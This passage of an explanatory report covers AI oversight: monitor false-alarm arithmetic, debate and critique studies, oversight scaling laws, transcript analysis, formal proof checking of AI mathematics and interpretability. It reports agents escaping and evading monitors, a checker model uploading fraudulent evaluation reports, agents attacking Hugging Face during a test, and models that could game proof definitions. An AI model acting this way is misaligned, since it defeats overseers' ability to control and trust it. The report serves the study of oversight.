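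The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so it seems to have begun on the day of the escape, five days before the announcement. The public did not learn that it had ended until 23 October. OpenAI had set its own agents to attack the research environment, fixed the weaknesses they found and barred the models from the internet. It reported finding no route out that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a more difficult route.

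OpenAI decided for itself when it was confident enough to resume training. An earlier review by METR and Redwood had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood still had not verified the company's repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A condition that outsiders could test would be more convincing. On 6 October, five days after the restart, a model that OpenAI was using to automatically check results tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation, according to Financiarul.

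In November OpenAI introduced a central system called Control Room, which can stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, every model under its control has to stop until the system is working again. The Insider also reports that the monitor can order a stop without waiting for a person. Staff would then judge whether the stop was justified after it had taken effect, so a slow decision would lose computing time but give the agents no further chance to do harm.

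## Experiments in using AI to help people check AI

Developers now produce more code, messages and agent records than their staff can read, so they increasingly give the first reading to another AI system. They hope that one person with AI help can check what many people could not check without it. The AI may pick out the few actions a person should review, or it may help the person judge a single difficult answer.

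### Automated monitors and false alarms

Harmless actions vastly outnumber harmful ones, so the number of reviewers a monitor requires depends mostly on how often it flags harmless actions by mistake. If 6 of the 600,000 actions an hour in the staffing example are harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones raises about 6,000 alarms an hour. About one in 1,100 of those alarms is real. If each alarm takes two minutes to review, checking them all requires 200 reviewers working at once. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% reduces that to 20.

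| Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions flagged | Alarms per hour | Real alarms | Reviewers at any moment | Harmful actions missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 6,005 | 1 in 1,100 | 200 | 14 |
| 99% | 1% | 6,006 | 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 605 | 1 in 110 | 20 | 14 |
| 60% | 0.1% | 604 | 1 in 170 | 20 | 58 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 65 | 1 in 12 | 2 | 14 |

Engineers can usually reduce false alarms by making a monitor less sensitive, but it then misses more harmful actions. If the catch rate falls to 60%, the company still needs only 20 reviewers, but 58 harmful actions a day get through instead of 14. The reviewers would not notice, because they see only what the monitor flags.

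Fewer false alarms should also reduce automation bias, since each reviewer sees a real alarm about every four hours with the 0.1% monitor, compared with every 37 hours with the 1% monitor.

A company can also run a second, more thorough monitor over what the first one flags. If the second monitor clears 90% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real alarms, about 600 false alarms and five real ones remain each hour. The second monitor can't catch anything the first one missed.

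Another option is to let the monitor decide the cases where it is confident and pass only the uncertain ones to a person. But then nobody checks the cases where the monitor is confident and wrong. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of automated judges of AI answers, cites such errors as a reason not to let any automated judge make consequential decisions alone.

### The cost of monitoring

Monitoring AI agents requires records of what they do, and complete records are expensive to keep. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) give the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities, fetch their credit histories and flag compliance risks. They argue that storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool use would be impractical. The records are also spread across several companies that don't share them.

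Running the monitor also takes computing power. Anthropic's classifiers, which check a model's outputs for forbidden content in real time, at first added 23% to the computing power needed to run the model. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, the company reduced this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and doing the more intensive analysis only on the small share that looked risky. This is encouraging for monitoring agents, although a harmful series of actions may be harder to recognise than a forbidden answer.

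Cybersecurity companies have dealt with the same problem for decades. Srikumar and Nguyen report that analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical signals, and that 71% of those in security operations centres experience burnout. An alert about an AI agent may take longer to judge than one about network traffic. If a bank's AI agent rejects a client, the reviewer has to decide whether the decision was defensible or discriminatory, which requires knowledge of banking as well as of alerts.

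To save money, network engineers often log only a sample of the traffic, such as one packet in 1,000. Sampling easily finds widespread behaviour, like the discussion of the attack that at one point made up most of the items on the agents' message board at OpenAI. But it is nearly useless for finding rare events. If 6 of the 600,000 actions in an hour are harmful and the company logs one in 1,000, it has about a 0.6% chance of recording any of them.

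Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring agents heavily where an error would be serious. An agent that checks loan applications would get more attention than one that summarises meetings. They also argue that companies can't replace monitoring with restrictions on what agents can do, because restrictions work only against failures that someone has predicted.

### Debate before a human judge

Even when a monitor sends the right case to a reviewer, the reviewer may not be able to tell whether the AI is wrong. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise systems more capable than themselves, usually with help from other AI systems. One of the best-known is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a less informed judge decides which is right. The judge only has to recognise which side's argument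 fails when the other side attacks it, not solve the problem.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that most AI users are in a similar position to a consultancy judge, because they have to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a long text. In 2023, debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Much of that advantage may have come from the debaters quoting the relevant passages, since later studies found smaller gains when the judge had all the information.

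The largest recent test with people is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026). Across five experiments, 507 people recruited online judged claims about scientific and technological developments that few non-experts know well. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Participants chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the general topic.

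Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards (from 38 to 53 of 92 people). In the consultancy group, where people questioned a single model instead, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rise after debate is statistically significant, but the debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve. Its final accuracy was about nine points higher than the consultancy group's, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. It was also less than eight points above the 50% expected from random guessing.

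Participants' confidence helped separate good judgments from bad ones. People who had read a debate were right 61% of the time overall, and 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only 28% of judgments were that confident, so an organisation relying on those would need another way to decide the remaining 72% of cases.

Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, gave the best result, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Groups who talked after reading the debate did not improve, going from 63.0% to 62.2%. Voting takes less time than a meeting, but a panel of three still takes three times as much reviewing time as one person. Each debate also ran to as many as 600 words, which takes more than two minutes to read. A debate about every alarm would therefore save no time compared with a two-minute review, and would be worthwhile only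 if it made the verdicts more accurate.

When Carro and colleagues replaced the people with AI judges weaker than the debaters, debate often failed to help. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These failures matter for cost because a company would like an AI to judge most debates and leave only the hardest to people.

### One critique instead of a debate

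A full debate may be unnecessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and another model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker AI judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The judge's score was the average of its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones. Hearing the critic as well as the proposer raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument had no measurable effect.

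The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right from wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims. In the two unsuccessful combinations, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's objections instead of testing them. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but a company could test for both conditions before it relies on a critic.

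Elasky and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2024 in which written critiques by models helped human reviewers find flaws in summaries and in code. The models sometimes described flaws that did not exist, which wastes reviewers' time as other false alarms do. The 2022 study also found that larger models wrote better critiques but produced work that was harder to criticise, so improvements in critiques may only keep pace with the growing difficulty of finding flaws.

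*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the models cooperate instead of competing. They reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a much weaker judge can verify. For code, one such point might be a single input for which they predict different results.

Researchers also use debate during training, with the judge's verdict as the model's reward. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of this kind of training. One found that it reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The other found that it improved mathematical reasoning but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

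Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight method of this kind in production. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of ways to make agents safer, says it is too early to rank these methods for agents in real use.

### How the skill gap affects oversight

The most systematic attempt to calculate how far a weaker overseer can be stretched is by Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an adversary that tries to get past it, and rate the players with the Elo system used in chess:

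probability that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((A − O) ÷ 400))

Here A is the adversary's rating in the game and O is the overseer's. Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning. An overseer rated 400 points below the adversary wins about 9% of games.

Each model also has a general rating from a public website where people compare chatbots' answers. Engels and colleagues let models of different strengths play each other and measured how much a higher general rating improved their play in each role. They expect play not to improve with small gains in general ability until a model reaches some minimum, then to improve steadily, and to level off once the model plays as well as the game allows.

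The table gives the overseer's estimated chance of success when the adversary's general rating is 400 points higher.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As a group of five, find the one player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
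| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate's score of 51.7% is by far the highest, but it barely beats the 50% a judge would get by guessing. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins. A more useful finding is that stronger judges did better at debate, while stronger debaters did hardly any better. In Backdoor Code, adversaries benefited more from greater ability than overseers did. If these patterns hold, debate should work better as judges become more capable, and finding hidden faults in code should become harder as models improve.

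These estimates already allow for a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. If the stronger model passes, it becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step.

A chain helps when the task favours the overseer. Suppose the final system is 800 points stronger than the first overseer, but the task gives any overseer an advantage worth 400 points, and general ability helps both sides equally. A direct check of the final system would then succeed 9% of the time. If a chain splits the gap into four checks of 200 points each, each check has a 76% chance of success, and all four succeed 33% of the time. Without the task's advantage, the same chain lowers the chance of success from 1% to about 0.3%, because each check is more likely to fail than succeed.

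Even 33% is far from what other industries accept. Engels and colleagues note that American nuclear reactors must keep the frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 per year. Their games were simplified, no humans took part, and the adversaries were prompted to deceive. A real chain could also do worse than the multiplication suggests, because a fault missed at one link may make the next overseer less trustworthy.

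### Reading long records with Transect

Transect, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), helps evaluators read agent records, which they often don't have time to do themselves. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that the institute's tests produce thousands of transcripts, each equivalent to dozens of pages. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found it infeasible to search every transcript by hand for cheating, so it used AI reviewers to help.

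To use Transect (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), an evaluator first defines the kinds of activity, such as debugging or writing up results, that matter in a type of test. A subject expert can help if necessary. Ordinary software then extracts recorded facts, including when the agent started other agents and how much text each produced. A language model labels the agent's activities using the evaluator's definitions. Transect puts the facts and labels on one timeline and links each label to the passage it describes, so the evaluator can check the label.

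In the paper's example, an agent had to turn a research question about machine learning into a finished paper. It started 79 other agents, and together they produced about 13 million tokens (words or pieces of words). At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 650 hours to read it all, or about 22 weeks at 30 productive hours a week.

Transect's timeline shows that the agents spent about three quarters of the tokens on drafting the paper and reviewing their own draft. Only 2 of the main agent's 580 outputs were labeled as forming hypotheses. The analysis also could not confirm 18 of the agent's 46 references in public databases, compared with 4 of 69 in a paper by human researchers on the same question. A score for the finished paper would have shown little of this.

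Reading transcripts can also uncover mistakes in the test. Researchers using an earlier tool called Docent noticed that a hacking test lacked software that the agent was trying to use. Adding the software raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%, according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent*.

Transect's labels could be wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each output five times, and all five labels matched for about 82% of outputs. This shows the labels are repeatable, but a model can make the same mistake five times. Pilditch and colleagues say that only a comparison with experts' own labels could show whether Transect's are correct, and they had no such comparison for this example. The agent that wrote the paper also ran on Claude Opus 4.7, so the model was in effect describing its own work.

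### When the monitor has the same faults

The main objection to using AI to check AI is that both systems may have the same faults. If a model doesn't identify its own action as harmful, a copy monitoring it may not either. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 1%, but if they miss the same actions, the second monitor adds nothing. With 6 harmful actions an hour, they would miss one or two a day in the first case and about 14 in the second. Two capable models might also cooperate against the judge, and Engels and colleagues don't include this possibility in their debates.

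Using different models should make such shared mistakes less common. Carro and colleagues compared panels of seven AI judges who discussed a debate before giving their final answers. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% on panels that mixed models from different companies, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% on panels of copies of one model. Judges in the minority on the single-model panels were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one, while the reverse was true on the mixed panels. The judges on the mixed panels also had prompts describing different personal backgrounds, so the choice of models may not explain the whole improvement. Models from different companies may still share mistakes because they learn from much of the same public text, and a developer may not want to send its internal records to a competitor's model.

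People can also audit a random sample of the actions the monitor passed as harmless. Bodkin and colleagues argue that sampling can reveal systematic failures of understanding with modest effort. It should also reveal monitor failures that affect many actions, but it is a poor way to find rare failures. In the earlier example, the 90% monitor misses about one harmful action among 990,000 that it passes, so people would have to review that many on average to find one. At two minutes each, this would take 33,000 hours.

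Planting harmful actions to test the monitor is much faster. If the monitor catches all of 300 varied examples, its true miss rate for actions of that kind is probably below 1%. This works only if the examples resemble what a real agent would do, and people may fail to imagine the same actions that the monitor fails to recognise.

The most convincing reply is to choose tasks that are easier to check than to do. Finding a fault in a program may take hours, but once a critic supplies an input that makes the program fail, anyone can run it and confirm the failure. The failure is real even if the critic is dishonest or has the same blind spots as the programmer. Formal proof checking applies this idea to mathematics. Not finding an input that makes a program fail proves much less, since a critic with the programmer's blind spots would miss the same faults.

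No quick test can check much of what agents do, such as whether an agent chose the right research question or treated a bank's client fairly. People also make mistakes when checking, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* includes these in its calculations. If a false claim survives one check 30% of the time, including human mistakes, it survives three independent checks only 2.7% of the time. A tired reviewer who repeats the same check three times gets much less protection.

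## Checking and understanding mathematics written by machines

Mathematics should be one of the easiest kinds of AI work to oversee, because mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof correct. They can also use formal proof checking, in which a small, trusted program verifies that each step of a proof follows from the stated axioms and definitions. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs that pass this check but that no one has read in full. Mathematicians can therefore know a result is right long before anyone understands why.

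### The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

Mathematicians first faced this situation in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to help prove the four-colour theorem. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Appel and Haken reduced the infinitely many possible maps to nearly 2,000 configurations, which a computer then checked. Nobody could realistically repeat those checks by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal version of the proof, which removed most of the remaining doubt but did not give a short explanation of why four colours are enough.

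Even a large panel of experts may be unable to check a proof fully, as happened with the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74% of space, the share filled by oranges in a grocer's pyramid. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof that combined about 300 pages of text with a large body of computer calculations. A leading journal appointed 12 referees, who reported after about four years that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not confirm all the calculations. Hales then led a project to write the whole proof in a form that a computer could check. He and about 20 collaborators finished in 2014, after 11 years.

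### The Navier–Stokes claim

AI can now do this kind of translation in hours. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. The question is whether the equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. Real water can't do this, so if the equations allow it, they would have stopped describing the fluid. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each.

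OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that this can happen, and a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and another model then spent 17 hours on the Lean version, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages. Reading those at 30 seconds each would take one person more than 12 years, but mathematicians can judge a proof without knowing how it was found.

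Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that three days after the announcement, the Clay Institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" but that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". The institute considers a solution only after it has been in print for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it. In OpenAI's proof, an outside force pushes the fluid, which the rules allow. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic claimed the same result without an outside force, but nobody can fully check it until they release a missing data file.

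### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model and sorted them into 372 families of related results. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science and a claimed solution to a 1940s problem about operator algebras, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group has not endorsed the findings.

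Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, and OpenAI says that some of the others could contain errors. In Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative says that about 50% of the results were published without full verification. That is less than the 58% without a Lean proof, perhaps because the company counted differently or had people check some results.

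The first errors came to light within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because one had a wrong sign in an argument that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 others. OpenAI says that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error that led to the withdrawals. OpenAI has promised to keep old versions public and to add more Lean proofs.

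So far, mathematicians have mostly given first impressions of the remaining manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve out of the roughly 4,000 it attempted. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

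One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. This follows from the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Problem, which says that every relevant zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. Alpöge published a Lean proof of the hypothesis in November, so the manuscript's conclusion is almost certainly true, but its argument could still contain a mistake.

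### Thirty-two years of refereeing

If two referees each spent 40 hours on every manuscript, reviewing all 722 would take 57,760 hours, or about 32 working years at 1,800 hours a year.

| Change to the estimate | Hours | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 57,760 | 32 |
| One referee per manuscript | 28,880 | 16 |
| 100 hours per referee | 144,400 | 80 |
| One main manuscript per family | 29,760 | 17 |
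| Only main manuscripts without a Lean proof | 17,280 | 10 |
| Only the share Buzzard found relevant (7 in 30) | 13,440 | 7 |

The figure of 40 hours is a guess, and it is too low for the longest proofs. In late October OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of another Millennium Problem. A referee with 40 hours would have about two minutes per page. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that outside mathematicians can't read the proof yet, because a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it.

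The work is also hard to divide among referees. A hundred of them could finish the 722 manuscripts in about four months of full-time work, but a number theorist can't referee a paper on operator algebras, and most referees also have teaching and research to do. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the average result took the model the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI could produce another 722 manuscripts long before anyone had refereed these.

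### What a formal proof check guarantees

Formal proof checking can replace most of this reading. In Lean, it works as follows:

1. Someone writes the definitions and the statement of the theorem in Lean. Many definitions come from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that experts have already reviewed.
2. A person or an AI system writes the proof as code.
3. Lean expands the code into a complete chain of elementary logical steps, with no gaps for a reader to fill.
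4. A small program called the kernel checks each step against the rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

If a proof passes a sound kernel's check, the statement follows from the axioms and definitions, regardless of whether the proof's author was honest, careful or human. An AI monitor or a human referee gives a much weaker guarantee, since either can overlook a faulty step.

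People still have to check that the proof uses only accepted axioms and leaves nothing out. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that a file can add its own axiom and so assume what it should prove. The command "sorry" lets an author skip a step. Both are easy to detect because Lean can list everything a theorem assumes.

The kernel could also have a bug. Lean has had bugs, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. Mathematicians can run an important proof through several versions.

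The hardest part is making sure the statement and its definitions mean what people intended. If they don't, Lean gives no error message, because the proof is valid for what the code states.

### A valid proof from a wrong definition

Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's 1742 conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that can be divided evenly only by 1 and itself. By mistake, the author leaves out the "only" condition and writes code that defines a prime as a whole number greater than 1 that can be divided evenly by 1 and itself.

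The missing word "only" makes every whole number greater than 1 a prime, since each can be divided by 1 and itself. The proof then takes one line. Any even number n greater than 2 equals 2 + (n − 2), and both parts are greater than 1, so both are "primes". For n = 6 this gives 2 + 4. The kernel would accept the proof because every step is valid, but it doesn't prove anything about real primes.

A mathematician could find this mistake in seconds by asking whether 4 counts as a prime under the definition. Noticing a missing condition in a definition that depends on 50 others is much harder, especially if only a few specialists know the subject. An AI system that writes the definitions as well as the proof, and is rewarded whenever the kernel accepts the proof, could learn to write definitions that make the theorem easy to prove.

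### How mathematicians checked the Riemann proof

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Anthropic's model Claude, shows how much human work a good formal statement can save. He released about 17.4 million lines of Lean code on 20 November. One person would need about 24 years to read it at 400 lines an hour, the speed assumed earlier for program code.

The people who run Lean and Mathlib certified the proof a day later. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the statement was the easiest part to trust because it was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had carefully reviewed it. The reviewers put the statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved that exact statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.

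Several checkers then accepted the proof. One took about 3 minutes and another about 28, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers have been formally proven unable to accept an incorrect proof. The reviewers ran the checks on an exported copy so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Sutherland's separate check found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

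This greatly increased oversight capacity, since people only had to study the statement and the definitions behind it, and could leave the 17 million lines to the checkers. The gain would be smaller for a result about objects that Mathlib doesn't yet define, because someone would first have to write the definitions and experts would have to review them.

### When the paper and the code differ

A valid Lean proof doesn't guarantee that a written proof of the same theorem is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The faulty proof rewrote the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. Astra's Lean proof used the correct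 form, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and passed the check.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The paper claims a bound that depends on four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result requires five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

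The study also argues that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical text, so no AI system can be certain of translating every proof faithfully. This argument concerns the hardest possible cases and doesn't show how often ordinary papers are mistranslated. It is easier to accept the study's practical conclusion that anyone who wants to learn from a paper or reuse one of its intermediate results still needs someone to referee it, even if the kernel has accepted the code.

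### Whether understanding will follow

Some results are useful even if nobody understands the proof. Many published theorems assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true, so mathematicians can now rely on them without knowing how Alpöge's proof works. The Navier–Stokes answer is less useful on its own. Buckmaster said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that deeper insight into the equations could lead to better models of turbulence and aircraft lift, but just knowing that a fluid can reach infinite speed in the equations doesn't provide that insight.

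This is why some mathematicians are disappointed by proofs they believe are correct. James Maynard of Oxford is 98 or 99% certain of Alpöge's proof, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. But he told NPR that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the 166-page paper "is not written for humans" and needs serious rewriting before it can help the field.

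*‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* in The Indian Express reports that the Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and return to a science "that centres human understanding". The association's members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, so its opposition was predictable. But the advisory group that OpenAI consulted has a related worry, that companies with private models could outpace the rest of the field and alienate mathematicians from their own subject.

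Others expect understanding to come later. Alpöge says that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense", but he plans to produce a version that people can read. By 22 November, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had published a draft that explains the methods. Michael Douglas of Harvard called the 722 manuscripts the start of "a new era".

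The economist Filipe Campante argues in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less* that experts who can explain AI's results will be in greater demand. His evidence comes from an experiment in which newspaper readers, after trying to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones, trusted all news less but more often visited a newspaper they knew. This evidence is rather distant from mathematics, and demand for explanations doesn't guarantee that enough people can provide them.

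A proof does not always lead to an explanation. Two decades after the original proof of the four-colour theorem, a simplified version still relied on a computer to check 633 configurations. An explanation will probably appear for the Riemann hypothesis, because many talented people want to find one. This is less likely for most of the 722 manuscripts, which would have to compete for the same experts.

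### Work without a complete specification

The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one sentence, and once its terms have precise definitions, that sentence contains everything a proof has to establish. Nobody can fault a valid proof for harmful side effects. Most tasks that people give AI agents have no such complete specification.

Suppose a company asks an agent to cut an office building's heating bill by 20%. The agent could turn the heating off, so the company sets a minimum temperature. The agent could then heat only the rooms that have thermometers, so the company adds a rule about the other rooms. Each rule prevents a problem someone has thought of. A checker could confirm that the agent obeyed all the rules, but not that the rules were complete. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a test with an automatic scorer. A rule for scoring a hacking exercise does not cover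 everything the agents should leave alone.

Some instructions also use words that people define differently. Mathematicians agree on what a prime is, so they can recognise the mistake in the Goldbach example. Bank managers, regulators and applicants may disagree about whether a lending decision was fair, and a formal definition would settle the matter only for those who accept it. Other tasks depend on facts that no proof can establish. Even if a program is proved never to pay the same invoice twice, it may still pay a fake one.

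Formal proof checking can still help with the parts of a system that people can specify. Microsoft originally developed Lean to verify that software works as intended. An engineer might prove that a payment system blocks every transfer above €1,000 unless a person has approved it. Reviewers could then concentrate on the smaller transfers and on whether the approvals were sensible. For behaviour that nobody can specify in advance, people have to rely on running tests, judging the results, or trying to work out from a model's internal computations why it acts as it does.

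## Reading a model's internals and its written reasoning

A developer can see every number in its model and record what each part does while the model runs. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from these internal computations. It takes less work to read the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts.

### Why trained models are opaque to their makers

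An engineer can find, read and change the line of code that sets a rule in ordinary software, but a language model has no such lines. Its developers write the program that trains it, and training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well and earns high rewards. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies a model learns this way "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

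A model's neurons are small units that each combine many numbers into one. Examining them one at a time doesn't help much. Most respond to several unrelated things, probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. If a neuron responds to French verbs, car parts and dates, an engineer learns very little from seeing it become active.

The model's own explanation can be wrong too. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel processes, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When they asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. It may have learned to explain arithmetic from text people wrote, while developing a different way of doing it.

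### Tracing one answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model, with a method called circuit tracing. In their simplest example, the model had to complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It correctly answered Austin. The researchers wanted to know whether it had first identified Texas or had simply memorised the answer. They worked as follows:

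1. They trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made of 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, so each is easier to interpret than a neuron.
2. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them. A feature that responds mainly to passages about Texas gets the label "Texas".
3. They calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the answer, then removed the weak influences. The result is a diagram called an attribution graph.
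4. They grouped features with related meanings, so that a person could follow the diagram.
5. They changed a group of features in the original model and checked whether the answer changed as the diagram predicted.

The diagram showed "Dallas" activating "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together leading to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered Sacramento, so it was using Texas as an intermediate step. The diagram also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, which means the model combined reasoning with a memorised shortcut.

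The last step is essential because the diagram describes the substitute, which *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, calls a replacement model. The substitute reproduces the original imperfectly and doesn't explain what determines which earlier words the original uses. A successful swap confirms that one group of features affects the answer, but the diagram may omit other influences.

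### The human cost and the success rate

Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this share is hard to quantify. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. The often-quoted "few hours of human effort" for a prompt of tens of words comes from Anthropic's summary. In the paper itself, the researchers are slightly more optimistic. They write that a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, but that checking it can take longer. Both figures are rough estimates by the method's inventors, for one model in early 2025.

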